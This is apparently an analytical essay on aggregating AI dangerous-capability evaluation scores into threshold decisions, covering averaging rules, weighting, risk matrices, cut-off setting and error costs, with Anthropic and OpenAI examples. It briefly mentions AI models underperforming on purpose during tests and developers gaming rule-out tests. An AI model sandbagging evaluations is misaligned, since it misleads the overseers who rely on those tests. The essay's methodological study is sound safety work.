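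In an arithmetic mean, stretching a test's scale has the same effect as raising its weight. To keep every verdict unchanged, the developer would have to divide acquisition's weight by 1.25. The geometric mean is less sensitive to stretching. Every AI model's result rises by the same 7.7%, so their order can't change, but they all move closer to a fixed cut-off. C's result rises from 55.4 to 59.7 and stays just below it.

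Some common scales depend on which AI models are in the comparison. Min–max normalisation gives the lowest scorer 0 and the highest 100. Applied to acquisition alone, it gives A 0, B 100 and C 66.7, which puts C's arithmetic mean at 63.9. If a new AI model then scores 95% on acquisition, C's normalised score falls to 40 and its mean to 55, which is back below the threshold even though C has not changed. Standardising scores by their average and standard deviation has the same weakness. These methods are suitable for ranking models, but a safety commitment needs a fixed reference point, such as the experts' average.

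The all-must-pass and any-pass rules don't need a common scale if each test has its own pass mark. The developer can then rescale a test's scores as it likes, provided it rescales the pass mark in the same way.

### Matching the rule to the harm

Which rule is right depends on how the abilities lead to harm. Suppose each score is the chance, in per cent, that a novice using the AI model completes one step of an attack, that the attack needs all three steps, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the whole attack is then the product:

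| AI model | Chance of completing all three steps | With a helper who has a 70% chance at acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 16% | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 57% |
| B | 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 27% | 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 30% |
| C | 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 17% | 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 24% |

The product is the cube of the geometric mean, so under these assumptions ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by the chance of success. A cut-off of 60 corresponds to a chance of 0.6³, or about 22%. The weakest step matters most, so raising A's acquisition score from 20 to 40 would double the chance of success, while raising its knowledge score from 90 to 100 would raise it by only a ninth. If each step is something a user either can or can't do, the all-must-pass rule fits even better.

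With the helper, each step depends on whichever is better at it, the AI model or the person, so A goes from the least dangerous of the three to by far the most dangerous. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the people in question can't supply the missing step themselves, so a scorecard has to specify which people it is about. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a well-funded team, which could presumably hire people for ordinary laboratory work, so a low score on that work should count for little. A low score on original ideas should count for more, because the threshold is about replacing the specialists who have them. On this reading, Anthropic's decision to give the experts' poor ratings more weight than two good automated scores makes sense, as long as the ratings are right.

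If the three scores are for alternative routes, such as three ways into a company's network, an attacker can pick the best one, so the highest score matters and the any-pass rule fits. Even this rule can be too lenient. With a cut-off of 60%, an AI model that gives an attacker a 55% chance of success on each route doesn't pass on any of them. But an attacker who can try all three has a 1 − 0.45³, or 91%, chance of succeeding at least once if the outcomes are independent.

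If the tests all reflect one ability, there is a strong case for averaging, because the errors partly cancel out. Suppose an AI model whose true level is 65 is tested three times, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The arithmetic mean wrongly falls below the threshold of 60 about 4% of the time. Under the all-must-pass rule, the developer would miss the AI model 40% of the time, since one unlucky result is enough. Under the any-pass rule, the developer would wrongly flag an AI model whose true level is 55 equally often. On a reflective reading, though, A's scores of 90, 90 and 20 look very odd, and the developer should find out what went wrong with the acquisition test before averaging.

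Real scorecards mix these cases, so I don't think any single rule can be right for a whole scorecard.

 A developer can average the tests of one skill, take the lowest result among the steps that an attack needs, and take the highest among alternative routes:

score = max over routes ( min over steps ( mean over tests ) )

The same logic applies within a step. If evading the screening of DNA orders is only one of several ways to obtain the material, the acquisition score should be the highest score among those ways. Mythos 5.1's low score on evading screening would then be reassuring only if it also scored low on the others.

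### The highest category and the single failed test

OpenAI's 2023 framework used the highest-category rule, under which one category rated "high" was enough to block release. This is the any-pass rule applied to whole domains. It fits them well because a model could cause a catastrophe through one domain, such as cyber, even if it is weak in others, such as persuasion. The rule also doesn't require weighting the domains.

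Using the highest category rating as the overall verdict requires the labels to mean the same thing in every category. If "high" is easier to reach in persuasion than in biology, the persuasion rating will determine most verdicts. An AI model rated "medium" in four categories also gets the same verdict as one rated "medium" in one and "low" in the rest, even though moderate autonomy might make moderate cyber skills more dangerous. Removing a category can only lower the highest rating or leave it unchanged, so when a developer drops one, an auditor should work out what the verdict would have been with it.

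Within a domain, developers often ask whether any one test rules the capability out. This amounts to the all-must-pass rule, because the threshold counts as met only if the AI model passes every such test. The logic is sound if each test covers a step that nobody can skip or get help with elsewhere. But each added test raises the chance of the more dangerous error, which is ruling out a capability the model has. Suppose a capable model has a 5% chance of failing any given rule-out test, perhaps because the testers used poor prompts. With five independent tests, the chance that the developer wrongly rules out the capability rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

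One remedy is to test each step twice and rule out the capability only if the AI model fails both tests of the same step. If the errors are independent, this lowers the chance of wrongly ruling out a five-step capability to about 1%. But they may well not be, since the same poor prompts could spoil both tests.

The all-must-pass rule is also the easiest to manipulate. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold needs only one low score, and could get it by training the AI model to be bad at a single task.

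### What weights do and don't control

An indicator's weight can be a misleading guide to its influence on the total, though people tend to read weights as statements of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) gives the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. The paper measures an indicator's influence by the share of the variation in the total that it accounts for on its own, which in the simplest case is its squared correlation with the total. Unequal spread distorts this influence, as with the hard test that dominated an equally weighted sum in an earlier example. Standardising the scores equalises their spread, but correlations between indicators still distort their influence. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, publications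 have an influence of 0.23 and the other two have 0.66 each. (The shares add up to more than 1 because correlated indicators account for some of the same variation.) Teaching then counts almost three times as much as publications, despite their equal weights.

An earlier version of the paper, *Ratings and rankings* (2011), gives figures for the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement. The ratio of teachers to students had a weight and an influence of 0.20, while recruiters' opinions had a weight of 0.10 but an influence of 0.54.

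Developers can't always fix this by changing the weights. Suppose a general virology test correlates at 0.7 with both a troubleshooting test and a design test, which correlate at only 0.2 with each other. With standardised scores, the only weights that give all three tests equal influence are −0.5 for virology and 0.75 for each of the others, so the developer would have to mark an AI model down for knowing more virology. Paruolo and colleagues found that, for most of the indices they studied, the correlations meant that no set of weights of zero or more could give the components their stated importance.

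In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) present software that searches for the weights that bring each indicator's influence closest to what was intended. The software also separates the influence an indicator has through its own weight from the influence it has through its correlations with other indicators. If an indicator's influence comes almost entirely from correlation, changing its weight will have very little effect. Becker and colleagues take negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem, and cite a case in which analysts concluded that the indicators should be shown side by side on a scoreboard instead of combined into a total.

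This criticism applies to weights as measures of importance, but not to weights as trade-offs. Kovacic draws this distinction in *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's research centre. The dean's weights are accurate as trade-offs, since ten more points for publications raise anyone's total by 3.3, whatever the correlations. A threshold verdict on one AI model depends on trade-offs of this kind. Influence matters when a developer says that expert ratings "count for half" of the scorecard. If the ratings hardly differ from one AI model to the next, they will rarely be the reason that one meets the threshold and another doesn't.

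### The Human Development Index changes its rule

In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) calls an index a "mashup" when its producer is free to choose almost everything, because theory gives little guidance on which indicators to include or how to weight them. His main complaint is that such indices contain unexamined trade-offs. His best example is the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

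Until 2010, the United Nations Development Programme added up the three components after rescaling them. It then switched to the geometric mean, mainly so that a country could no longer make up for a low component at a constant rate. Ravallion calculated how much national income per person a country could give up for an extra year of life expectancy without lowering its score. The amount was almost $9,000 in the richest countries and about 50 cents in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's income was so low that improving the other components barely raised its score, and it would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the country just above it.

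Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who were on the team behind the 2010 report, replied that the index was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't show what anyone values. They also attributed the low figures to the index giving less weight to income as income rises. Ravallion answered that the weight on life expectancy matters just as much, and that any index puts a value on one thing relative to another, whether or not anybody means to maximise it. I find this especially convincing for threshold scorecards, because a developer acts on the result.

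 The reply does have some force against the 50 cents, which nobody proposed as a policy.

Likewise, one more point of knowledge raises A's arithmetic mean by 0.33 but its geometric mean by only 0.20, while one more point of acquisition raises the geometric mean by 0.89. A developer who tracks the geometric mean will therefore see little change as A's knowledge improves. That is correct if acquisition is the obstacle, but if a helper can handle acquisition, the geometric mean dangerously understates A's progress.

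Ravallion prefers a "dashboard" that shows the components separately. This works well for a government that can address poor schooling and poor health with different policies. But a developer deciding whether a threshold is met needs a single answer. With only a dashboard, the decision maker combines the components in their head, where an auditor can't inspect the process. Publishing both the components and the rule for combining them avoids this.

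### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine two ratings in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They also give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

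For example, a small matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a hazard high risk if both scores are high, medium if one is, and low if neither is. The true risk is likelihood times severity. Suppose that worse hazards are always rarer, so that the two scores add up to 0.9. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.8 and a severity of 0.1 is then rated medium, with a true risk of 0.08, while one with 0.45 for both is rated low, with a true risk of about 0.20. Under this assumption, every medium hazard has a true risk below 0.2 and every low one has a true risk of at least 0.2. Whenever two hazards get different ratings, the matrix therefore ranks them in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them at random.

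The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that negative correlations between frequency and severity are quite common. They are plausible for AI misuse, where fraud is frequent but does limited harm, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and catastrophic.

The published defence of risk matrices is mostly practical. Talbot (2018) acknowledges that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, but values them for getting timely results in workshops and for presenting data. Those are reasonable grounds for using a matrix to start a discussion, but they don't rebut the criticism that its ratings can be wrong. Even Cox recommends caution and careful explanation rather than abolition. His minimum standard, weak consistency, requires every risk with the top rating to be larger than every risk with the bottom one. The small matrix meets this standard because two highs always multiply to more than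 0.25 and two lows never do. A developer could therefore trust it to separate "high" from "low", but would need actual estimates for any comparison involving "medium".

### Sensitivity analysis

Since so many of these choices are debatable, the OECD recommends repeating the calculation with different ones. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the result varies, and sensitivity analysis shows which choices are responsible. For the three AI models, four rules and two scales for acquisition give eight combinations. These are the rules under which each AI model meets the threshold:

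| AI model | Acquisition as a percentage | Acquisition relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Arithmetic mean, any-pass | Arithmetic mean, any-pass |
| B | All four | All four |
| C | Any-pass | Arithmetic mean, any-pass |

B's verdict doesn't depend on the rule or the scale. A's depends only on the rule, so arguing about the experts' average would be pointless for A. C's depends on both.

The weights can vary too. With the original scores and the arithmetic mean, A meets the threshold whenever acquisition's weight is at most 3/7. If every set of weights is equally likely, A meets the threshold 67% of the time, B 100%, and C 40%.

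A developer should report how often the verdict changes between alternative versions of the score, as well as how closely those versions correlate. The World Bank rates the policies of poor countries and allocates cheap loans using an index of these ratings that gives extra weight to governance. Ravallion found that this index correlates at 0.96 with an equally weighted version. Switching from equal weights to the governance-heavy version would still change the allocation by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries, because the loans respond very strongly to the index. A cut-off makes the response even more abrupt, since a one-point difference can decide whether safeguards apply.

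Sensitivity analysis can't determine which rule is right. The 67% for A is not the probability that A is dangerous. If the attack needs all three steps and nobody can help with acquisition, the arithmetic mean is the wrong rule, however many sets of weights put A above the cut-off. The analysis also can't account for what the developer left out. A skill that no test measures has a weight of zero in every run, so the verdict on B could be wrong even if it is the same in all of them.

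The OECD says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible composite, because the main challenge is getting the theoretical model right. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, reach a similar conclusion about economists who use an index in place of a latent variable in a regression. They prove that no weighted sum of indicators can guarantee correct estimates of every effect in the regression, even with unlimited data, and argue that the usual robustness checks can't make up for an undisciplined choice of measurement model. The model should also come first for a threshold verdict, even though it isn't a regression. The developer should write down how the abilities would lead to harm and who could fill the gaps, then derive the rule from that account before the results come in. Sensitivity analysis can then identify the verdicts, like A's, that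 depend on that account.

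## Setting the score that triggers a commitment

Once a developer has a rule for combining its test results, it needs a cut-off at which its commitment takes effect. The testing researcher Michael Kane distinguishes the performance standard, which is the lowest level of ability adequate for some purpose, from the passing score, which is the point on a test's scale that represents that level. For CB-1 in the Mythos 5.1 decision, the standard is significant help to people with a basic technical education, and the nearest thing to a passing score is 0.80 on the long virology tasks. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, teaches the distinction to people who set pass marks for school and licensing exams. Methods for setting those marks start from judgements about either the questions or real test-takers. AI developers can adapt both kinds, and they can also work back from a level of risk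 they would tolerate.

### Imagining a borderline AI model

In 1971, William Angoff described the best-known method for setting a cut-off, which he credited to Ledyard Tucker. Each judge on a panel imagines a test-taker exactly on the borderline and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's cut-off, and the panel's cut-off is the average across judges.

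For a biology scorecard, the judges would imagine the weakest AI model that still gives a novice significant help. If a judge estimates its chances of passing five tasks at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, they add up to 3.0, so the cut-off is three tasks out of five, or 60%.

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, recommend letting the judges discuss large differences and revise their estimates. They also recommend a "reality check" against real scores, because judging an imaginary person is difficult. Judging an imaginary AI model must be harder still, because biologists have little experience of models at exactly the dangerous level, whereas teachers have met many weak students, and because AI models often fail at things that people find easy.

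Even if the estimates behind an Angoff cut-off are right, a borderline test-taker has only about a 50% chance of passing. A developer that used the cut-off without a safety margin would therefore miss about half of the AI models exactly at the threshold.

On the reflective reading, the borderline is one point on the latent variable, and a harder set of questions would give a lower cut-off score for the same ability. On the formative reading, AI models can be borderline in many ways, since one might know a lot but be bad at troubleshooting while another is the reverse. Two judges who imagine different borderline models will disagree on almost every question without either being wrong. They would do better to judge whole profiles of results, as in the Body of Work method for school tests, where judges read all of a student's answers together before assigning a level.

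### Comparing with groups of known skill

In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort real test-takers into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. The usual cut-off is the score at which half of the test-takers are qualified. Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest theoretical rationale, but suggest at least 100 people in each group. No developer has 100 AI models that it knows to be dangerous, so developers usually compare their models with human experts.

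OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how much depends on the choice of experts and test. ChatGPT agent is an AI model that can browse the web and use a computer, and OpenAI compared it with several of its earlier models:

| Biology test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average person tested: 40% | All the AI models scored higher, including the older GPT-4o |
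| 108 open-ended questions about faulty lab protocols | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | All the AI models scored lower than both |
| Questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | All the AI models scored between the two |

OpenAI would have passed the cut-off by the time of GPT-4o if it were set at the virology average, but still hadn't passed it on the protocol test. On the third test, whether it passed depends on which experts are counted.

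A reflective reading assumes that equal scores mean equal ability in people and AI models. That is doubtful, because a virologist who gets 40% on written questions also has years of practice that the questions don't test. On a formative reading, an AI model that matches experts on one component may not match them on the others. Using experts' scores as the threshold also has to be justified under either reading. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, gives the example of a California school-leaving exam whose pass mark was the median score of graduating seniors. That mark shows how a student compares with other students but not how much a school-leaver needs to know. Likewise, the average virologist's score may have little to do with how much help a novice would need to become dangerous.

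### Working back from a tolerated risk

Developers can also start with the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three steps: state how much risk is tolerable, model the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and find the abilities at which the risk would exceed that level. Other industries have explicit limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

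AI developers mostly skip the first step. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, they use capabilities as a proxy for risk without stating how likely or severe a harm they would accept.

The last step is to turn test scores into probabilities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They asked cybersecurity experts to imagine a criminal gang that had already got into a large company's systems by email, and to estimate the gang's chance of developing and deploying malware with help from an AI model, given the hardest puzzle the model could solve. The gang's chance without AI was set at 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and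 at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The experts worked in two groups, and a regulator that tolerates a chance of up to 50% would set a different cut-off depending on which group's estimates it used. For an AI model that can solve a puzzle that took people 244 minutes, the first group's final estimates average 58% and the second group's 33%. The first group thought many gangs lack technical skill and would gain a lot. The second thought isolated puzzles are weak evidence about real malware, which involves many interconnected problems. Only seven experts answered for every puzzle, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading the question. But a larger panel wouldn't necessarily settle a disagreement about what the puzzles measure.

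The first group also rated an AI model that could solve a 123-minute puzzle as slightly less useful to the gang than one that could solve a 42-minute puzzle (39% against 42%). One expert explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious but needed less creativity. A cut-off in minutes assumes that puzzles that take longer require more of the relevant skill, which is a reflective assumption.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to risk models with tens of parameters, and experts estimate each parameter at five capability levels. This suits the formative reading, in which many combinations of abilities can produce the same risk. In the earlier example of a three-step attack, scores of 60, 60 and 60 give a 22% chance of success, and so do scores of 90, 90 and 27. If 22% is the limit, the cut-off is a boundary made up of all the combinations that give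 22%, so a score on one test cannot represent it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They also warn that a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

### Are all cut-offs arbitrary?

Glass thought that none of the methods for setting exam pass marks worked. In a 1978 article, he called standard setting "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". His best evidence is an experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which the same eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for the same professional exam. One method put the mark at 69% of the questions and the other at 46%. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower.

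He also denied that there is a cutoff to find. Skill runs along a continuum, and for any "minimum" reading level someone could point to successful parents who read less well. Toxicologists gave up looking for a "minimal lethal dose" because no dose kills most animals while a slightly smaller one kills none.

Defenders of cut-offs, including James Popham, replied that a judgement need not be capricious. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn summarises Popham and Michael Scriven as also arguing that using cut-offs to improve education justifies them, but isn't sure this summary is entirely fair to them. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law. He cares whether the judges properly follow a rational procedure, and doesn't refer to a "true" cut-off that they could get right or wrong.

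Glass is right that there is no correct cutoff score to discover, and this applies to reflective scorecards too. An AI model can have a real level of ability that testers might misjudge, but there is no natural cutoff at which stronger safeguards become worthwhile. The replies to Glass are right that some cutoffs are still better than others. Due process helps stop a developer from moving the cutoff after seeing the results, but a panel can follow every rule and still choose a dangerous one.

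Glass preferred to avoid pass marks where possible. That is hard for a developer, which must either switch on a set of safeguards or leave it off. The developer can at least set the pass mark by weighing the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### What the mistakes cost

A developer can make two mistakes. A false alarm means adding safeguards for an AI model that is below the threshold, and a miss means failing to add them for one that is above it. Let p be the probability that the AI model is over the threshold, given the test results. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false alarm, and not acting has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

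(1 − p)·C_false alarm < p·C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act when p exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

To turn this into a score, suppose the threshold is a true level of 60 and the test has a standard error of 6. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal curve and that the developer had no prior view of the AI model's level. An AI model that scores x is then over the threshold with probability Φ((x − 60)/6), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. This probability reaches 10% at 1.28 standard errors below the threshold:

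60 − 1.28 × 6 ≈ 52.3

So the developer should act from about 52.3, which is a safety margin of 7.7 points. The margin depends on the costs and on the precision of the test:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when p exceeds | Cut-off with standard error 6 | Cut-off with standard error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 9 times | 10% | 52.3 | 56.2 |
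| 19 times | 5% | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| 99 times | 1% | 46.0 | 53.0 |

Zieky and Perie apply the same reasoning to exams, where passing someone unqualified is often worse than failing someone qualified. If it is twice as bad, they set the pass mark at the score where 67% of test-takers are qualified, and if it is three times as bad, at the score where 75% are.

Glass knew of this approach and objected that weighing the two kinds of error also takes judgement. It does, but the cut-off isn't very sensitive to the weights. Two people who disagree about whether a miss is 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm would set cut-offs only about two points apart, whereas the two methods in the exam experiment differed by 23 percentage points.

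Prior beliefs can matter more. If the developer expected a level of 50 before testing, give or take 6, the same rule wouldn't require it to act until the score reached 59.1. An optimistic expectation can therefore remove almost all of the safety margin, so an auditor should ask what the developer assumed before testing.

If the threshold is defined as a value of a composite score, the standard error covers only noise in the inputs. If the threshold is about uplift or danger, the standard error should also include uncertainty about the weights and about skills that no test covers, so the margin needs to be larger.

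### When testers don't get the best out of an AI model

The calculation so far treats errors as equally likely to raise or lower a score. But poor prompts, missing tools or too little time usually lower it.

Suppose an AI model would score 62 with the best set-up, but the testers' set-up lowers its scores by 6 points on average, so they scatter around 56. If one run gives 56 with a standard error of 6, the probability that the true score is over 60 is 25%, and a developer using the nine-to-one weighting acts. If 16 runs average 56, the standard error falls to 6/√16, or 1.5, and the probability is only 0.4%, so the developer doesn't act. The extra runs make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, because they all use the same flawed set-up and averaging them doesn't remove the 6-point error.

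A developer can allow for this by adding an estimate of the missing points. If better set-ups have usually added about 4 points, give or take 3, the corrected level is 60, with a standard error of √(1.5² + 3²), or 3.4. The probability of being over the threshold is then 50%.

To estimate the gap, testers have to change the set-up. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made low-level code 190 times as fast with the standard tools, according to the summary page *Claude Opus 4.6*. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that an experimental set of tools raised this to 427 times. Anthropic's testers associate a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model was below that mark with the standard tools and above it with the experimental ones.

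Published error bars usually don't account for the choice of test questions. OpenAI's 95% intervals for ChatGPT agent reflect how much the agent's answers to the same questions vary between attempts. OpenAI notes that these intervals can understate the uncertainty on small tests, since a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

An AI model might also do badly on purpose, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal that either. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this in 1,000 test transcripts from Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged.

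### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, called the ASL-3 Standard, without having determined that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company might remove or adjust them if it concludes that the model is below the threshold.

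Anthropic's policy at the time required the safeguards for any AI model that had reached a threshold, and also for any that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. That phrase describes a safety margin without giving a number. On a plain reading, doubt alone was enough to trigger the commitment, so the safeguards look less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests.

A false alarm would have done fairly little harm. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate questions and require a moderate amount of extra computing. Because this harm is small compared with a possible catastrophe, the rule favours acting even at a small probability.

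In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better than o3. Seven experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

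OpenAI's previous AI models had already been close to High, and its main reason was that steps which look minor individually can together move an AI model past the threshold. This is a good argument against judging each AI model only by its improvement on the last one. If each new AI model gains two points on a test with a standard error of six, each gain looks like noise, but five of them add up to ten points.

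*Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI went on to treat GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, and the *GPT-5.6 August update* did the same for two models in 2026.

### Surveys in place of saturated tests

Anthropic explained in February 2026 why its thresholds had been less useful than it hoped. It had expected them to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

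A rule-out test that every new AI model passes no longer lowers p in the error-cost rule. The developer should then act unless it has other evidence that p is small.

Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was hard to assess against the threshold for automating AI research, which was also at issue in Anthropic's determination of November 2026. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so they could no longer help rule out the capability. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

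Staff also estimated how much more productive the AI model made them. The answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the system card as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. If all 16 gave a figure, dropping one 700% answer would lower the mean to about 115%. The spread could come from error or from real differences in how much people in different jobs gained. On a formative reading, the highest answers might come from the jobs that the AI model is closest to automating, and the median would not show them.

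A staff survey resembles the exam methods in which judges rate real test-takers, and its clear advantage over a benchmark is that staff see the AI model doing the work the threshold is about. A panel of 16 is not unusually small, since Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges for exams. But they also require judges to have no personal incentive to be strict or lenient, and employees of a company that wants to release its product don't meet that condition. Adding employees wouldn't help, because they would have the same incentive. Outside researchers who had used the AI model for similar work would make a better panel, or at least a useful second one.

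In *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 with its existing safeguards, but thinks the system for deciding this had broken down. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic going ahead based on a staff survey once the rule-out tests no longer worked. If a model does very well on every test for a property, Mowshowitz argues, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests.

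Other critics object to the language of precaution. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader asked how a model reaching ASL-3 differs from being treated as if it had, and whether the difference meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but a developer that never declares that a model has crossed a threshold can delay anything else it promised to do at that point. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's release, makes a related complaint that standards are vague and that outsiders can't check a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard.

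Developers need some flexibility because tests go out of date, and a fixed score on a bad test doesn't protect anyone. In 2025, both companies used that flexibility to add safeguards that their evidence didn't strictly require. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic used it to judge that the model was below a threshold that its tests could no longer rule out. The burden of the safeguards may partly explain the difference. Anthropic could implement the ASL-3 safeguards on its own, but it has written that those for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. A false alarm at those levels is a greater burden, which justifies less caution under the error-cost rule, but also gives a company the strongest motive to find that p is small.

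A developer can limit this by stating in advance what happens when a test saturates, for example that the threshold counts as met until better evidence rules it out. It can also publish its estimate of p and the cost ratio behind each decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a threshold be specific enough that separate evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. An auditor could test this by giving the developer's evidence to two independent panels and comparing their verdicts.

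## Checking scores against real-world harm and uplift

A developer can set a cut-off carefully and still not know whether AI models above it are more dangerous than those below it. To find out, the developer needs a criterion, which is an outcome outside the scorecard that the score should predict. Criterion validity is how well the score predicts that outcome. Universities check entrance exams this way by comparing students' exam scores with their later grades.

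### Why the catastrophe can't be the criterion

For a biological threshold, the obvious criterion is an attack that an AI model helped someone carry out. Such attacks are so rare that their absence proves little. If fifty AI models each spent a year in public use and none contributed to an attack, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that each model's yearly chance of contributing to one is below about 6%. That limit is far too high to be reassuring, and getting more informative data would require letting attacks happen.

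Safeguards also hide the relationship between scores and harm. If a developer protects every AI model above the threshold and the protection works, no model causes harm on either side of it. The scores then don't correlate with harm, even if they correctly identified the dangerous models. Universities have a mild form of this problem when they compare admission scores with later grades, since they never see the grades of applicants they turned down. Harm also depends on defences, so its relationship to the scores can change from year to year.

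Medical researchers often measure blood pressure because strokes are too rare to count in a small trial. AI testers can likewise use a chain of intermediate outcomes. A test score should predict how well the AI model does an expert's work, this should predict how much the model helps people, and the help should predict harm. If each stage depends only on the one before it, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply:

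r(score, harm) = r(score, expert work) · r(expert work, uplift) · r(uplift, harm)

If the three successive links between the score and the harm have correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the score and the harm correlate at only 0.24. The score then explains about 6% of the variation in harm, even though each link can look reasonably strong on its own.

### From test scores to good advice

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. AI models already scored near the maximum on most of the public question sets. Some questions also matched the threat poorly. For example, one set asks an AI model to find errors that the question writers planted in published protocols, but an attacker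 could look up the correct version.

Companies described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is a good sign that an AI model adds little risk, but a high score is very ambiguous. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

The Virology Capabilities Test has been considered the most informative of the common benchmarks because it asks about practical laboratory problems. By 2025 the leading AI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that AI models frequently gave incorrect advice to participants in a laboratory trial in summer 2025. The organisers had chosen the models partly for their scores on this test. So even the link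 between test scores and good advice was weaker than the comparison with experts suggested.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

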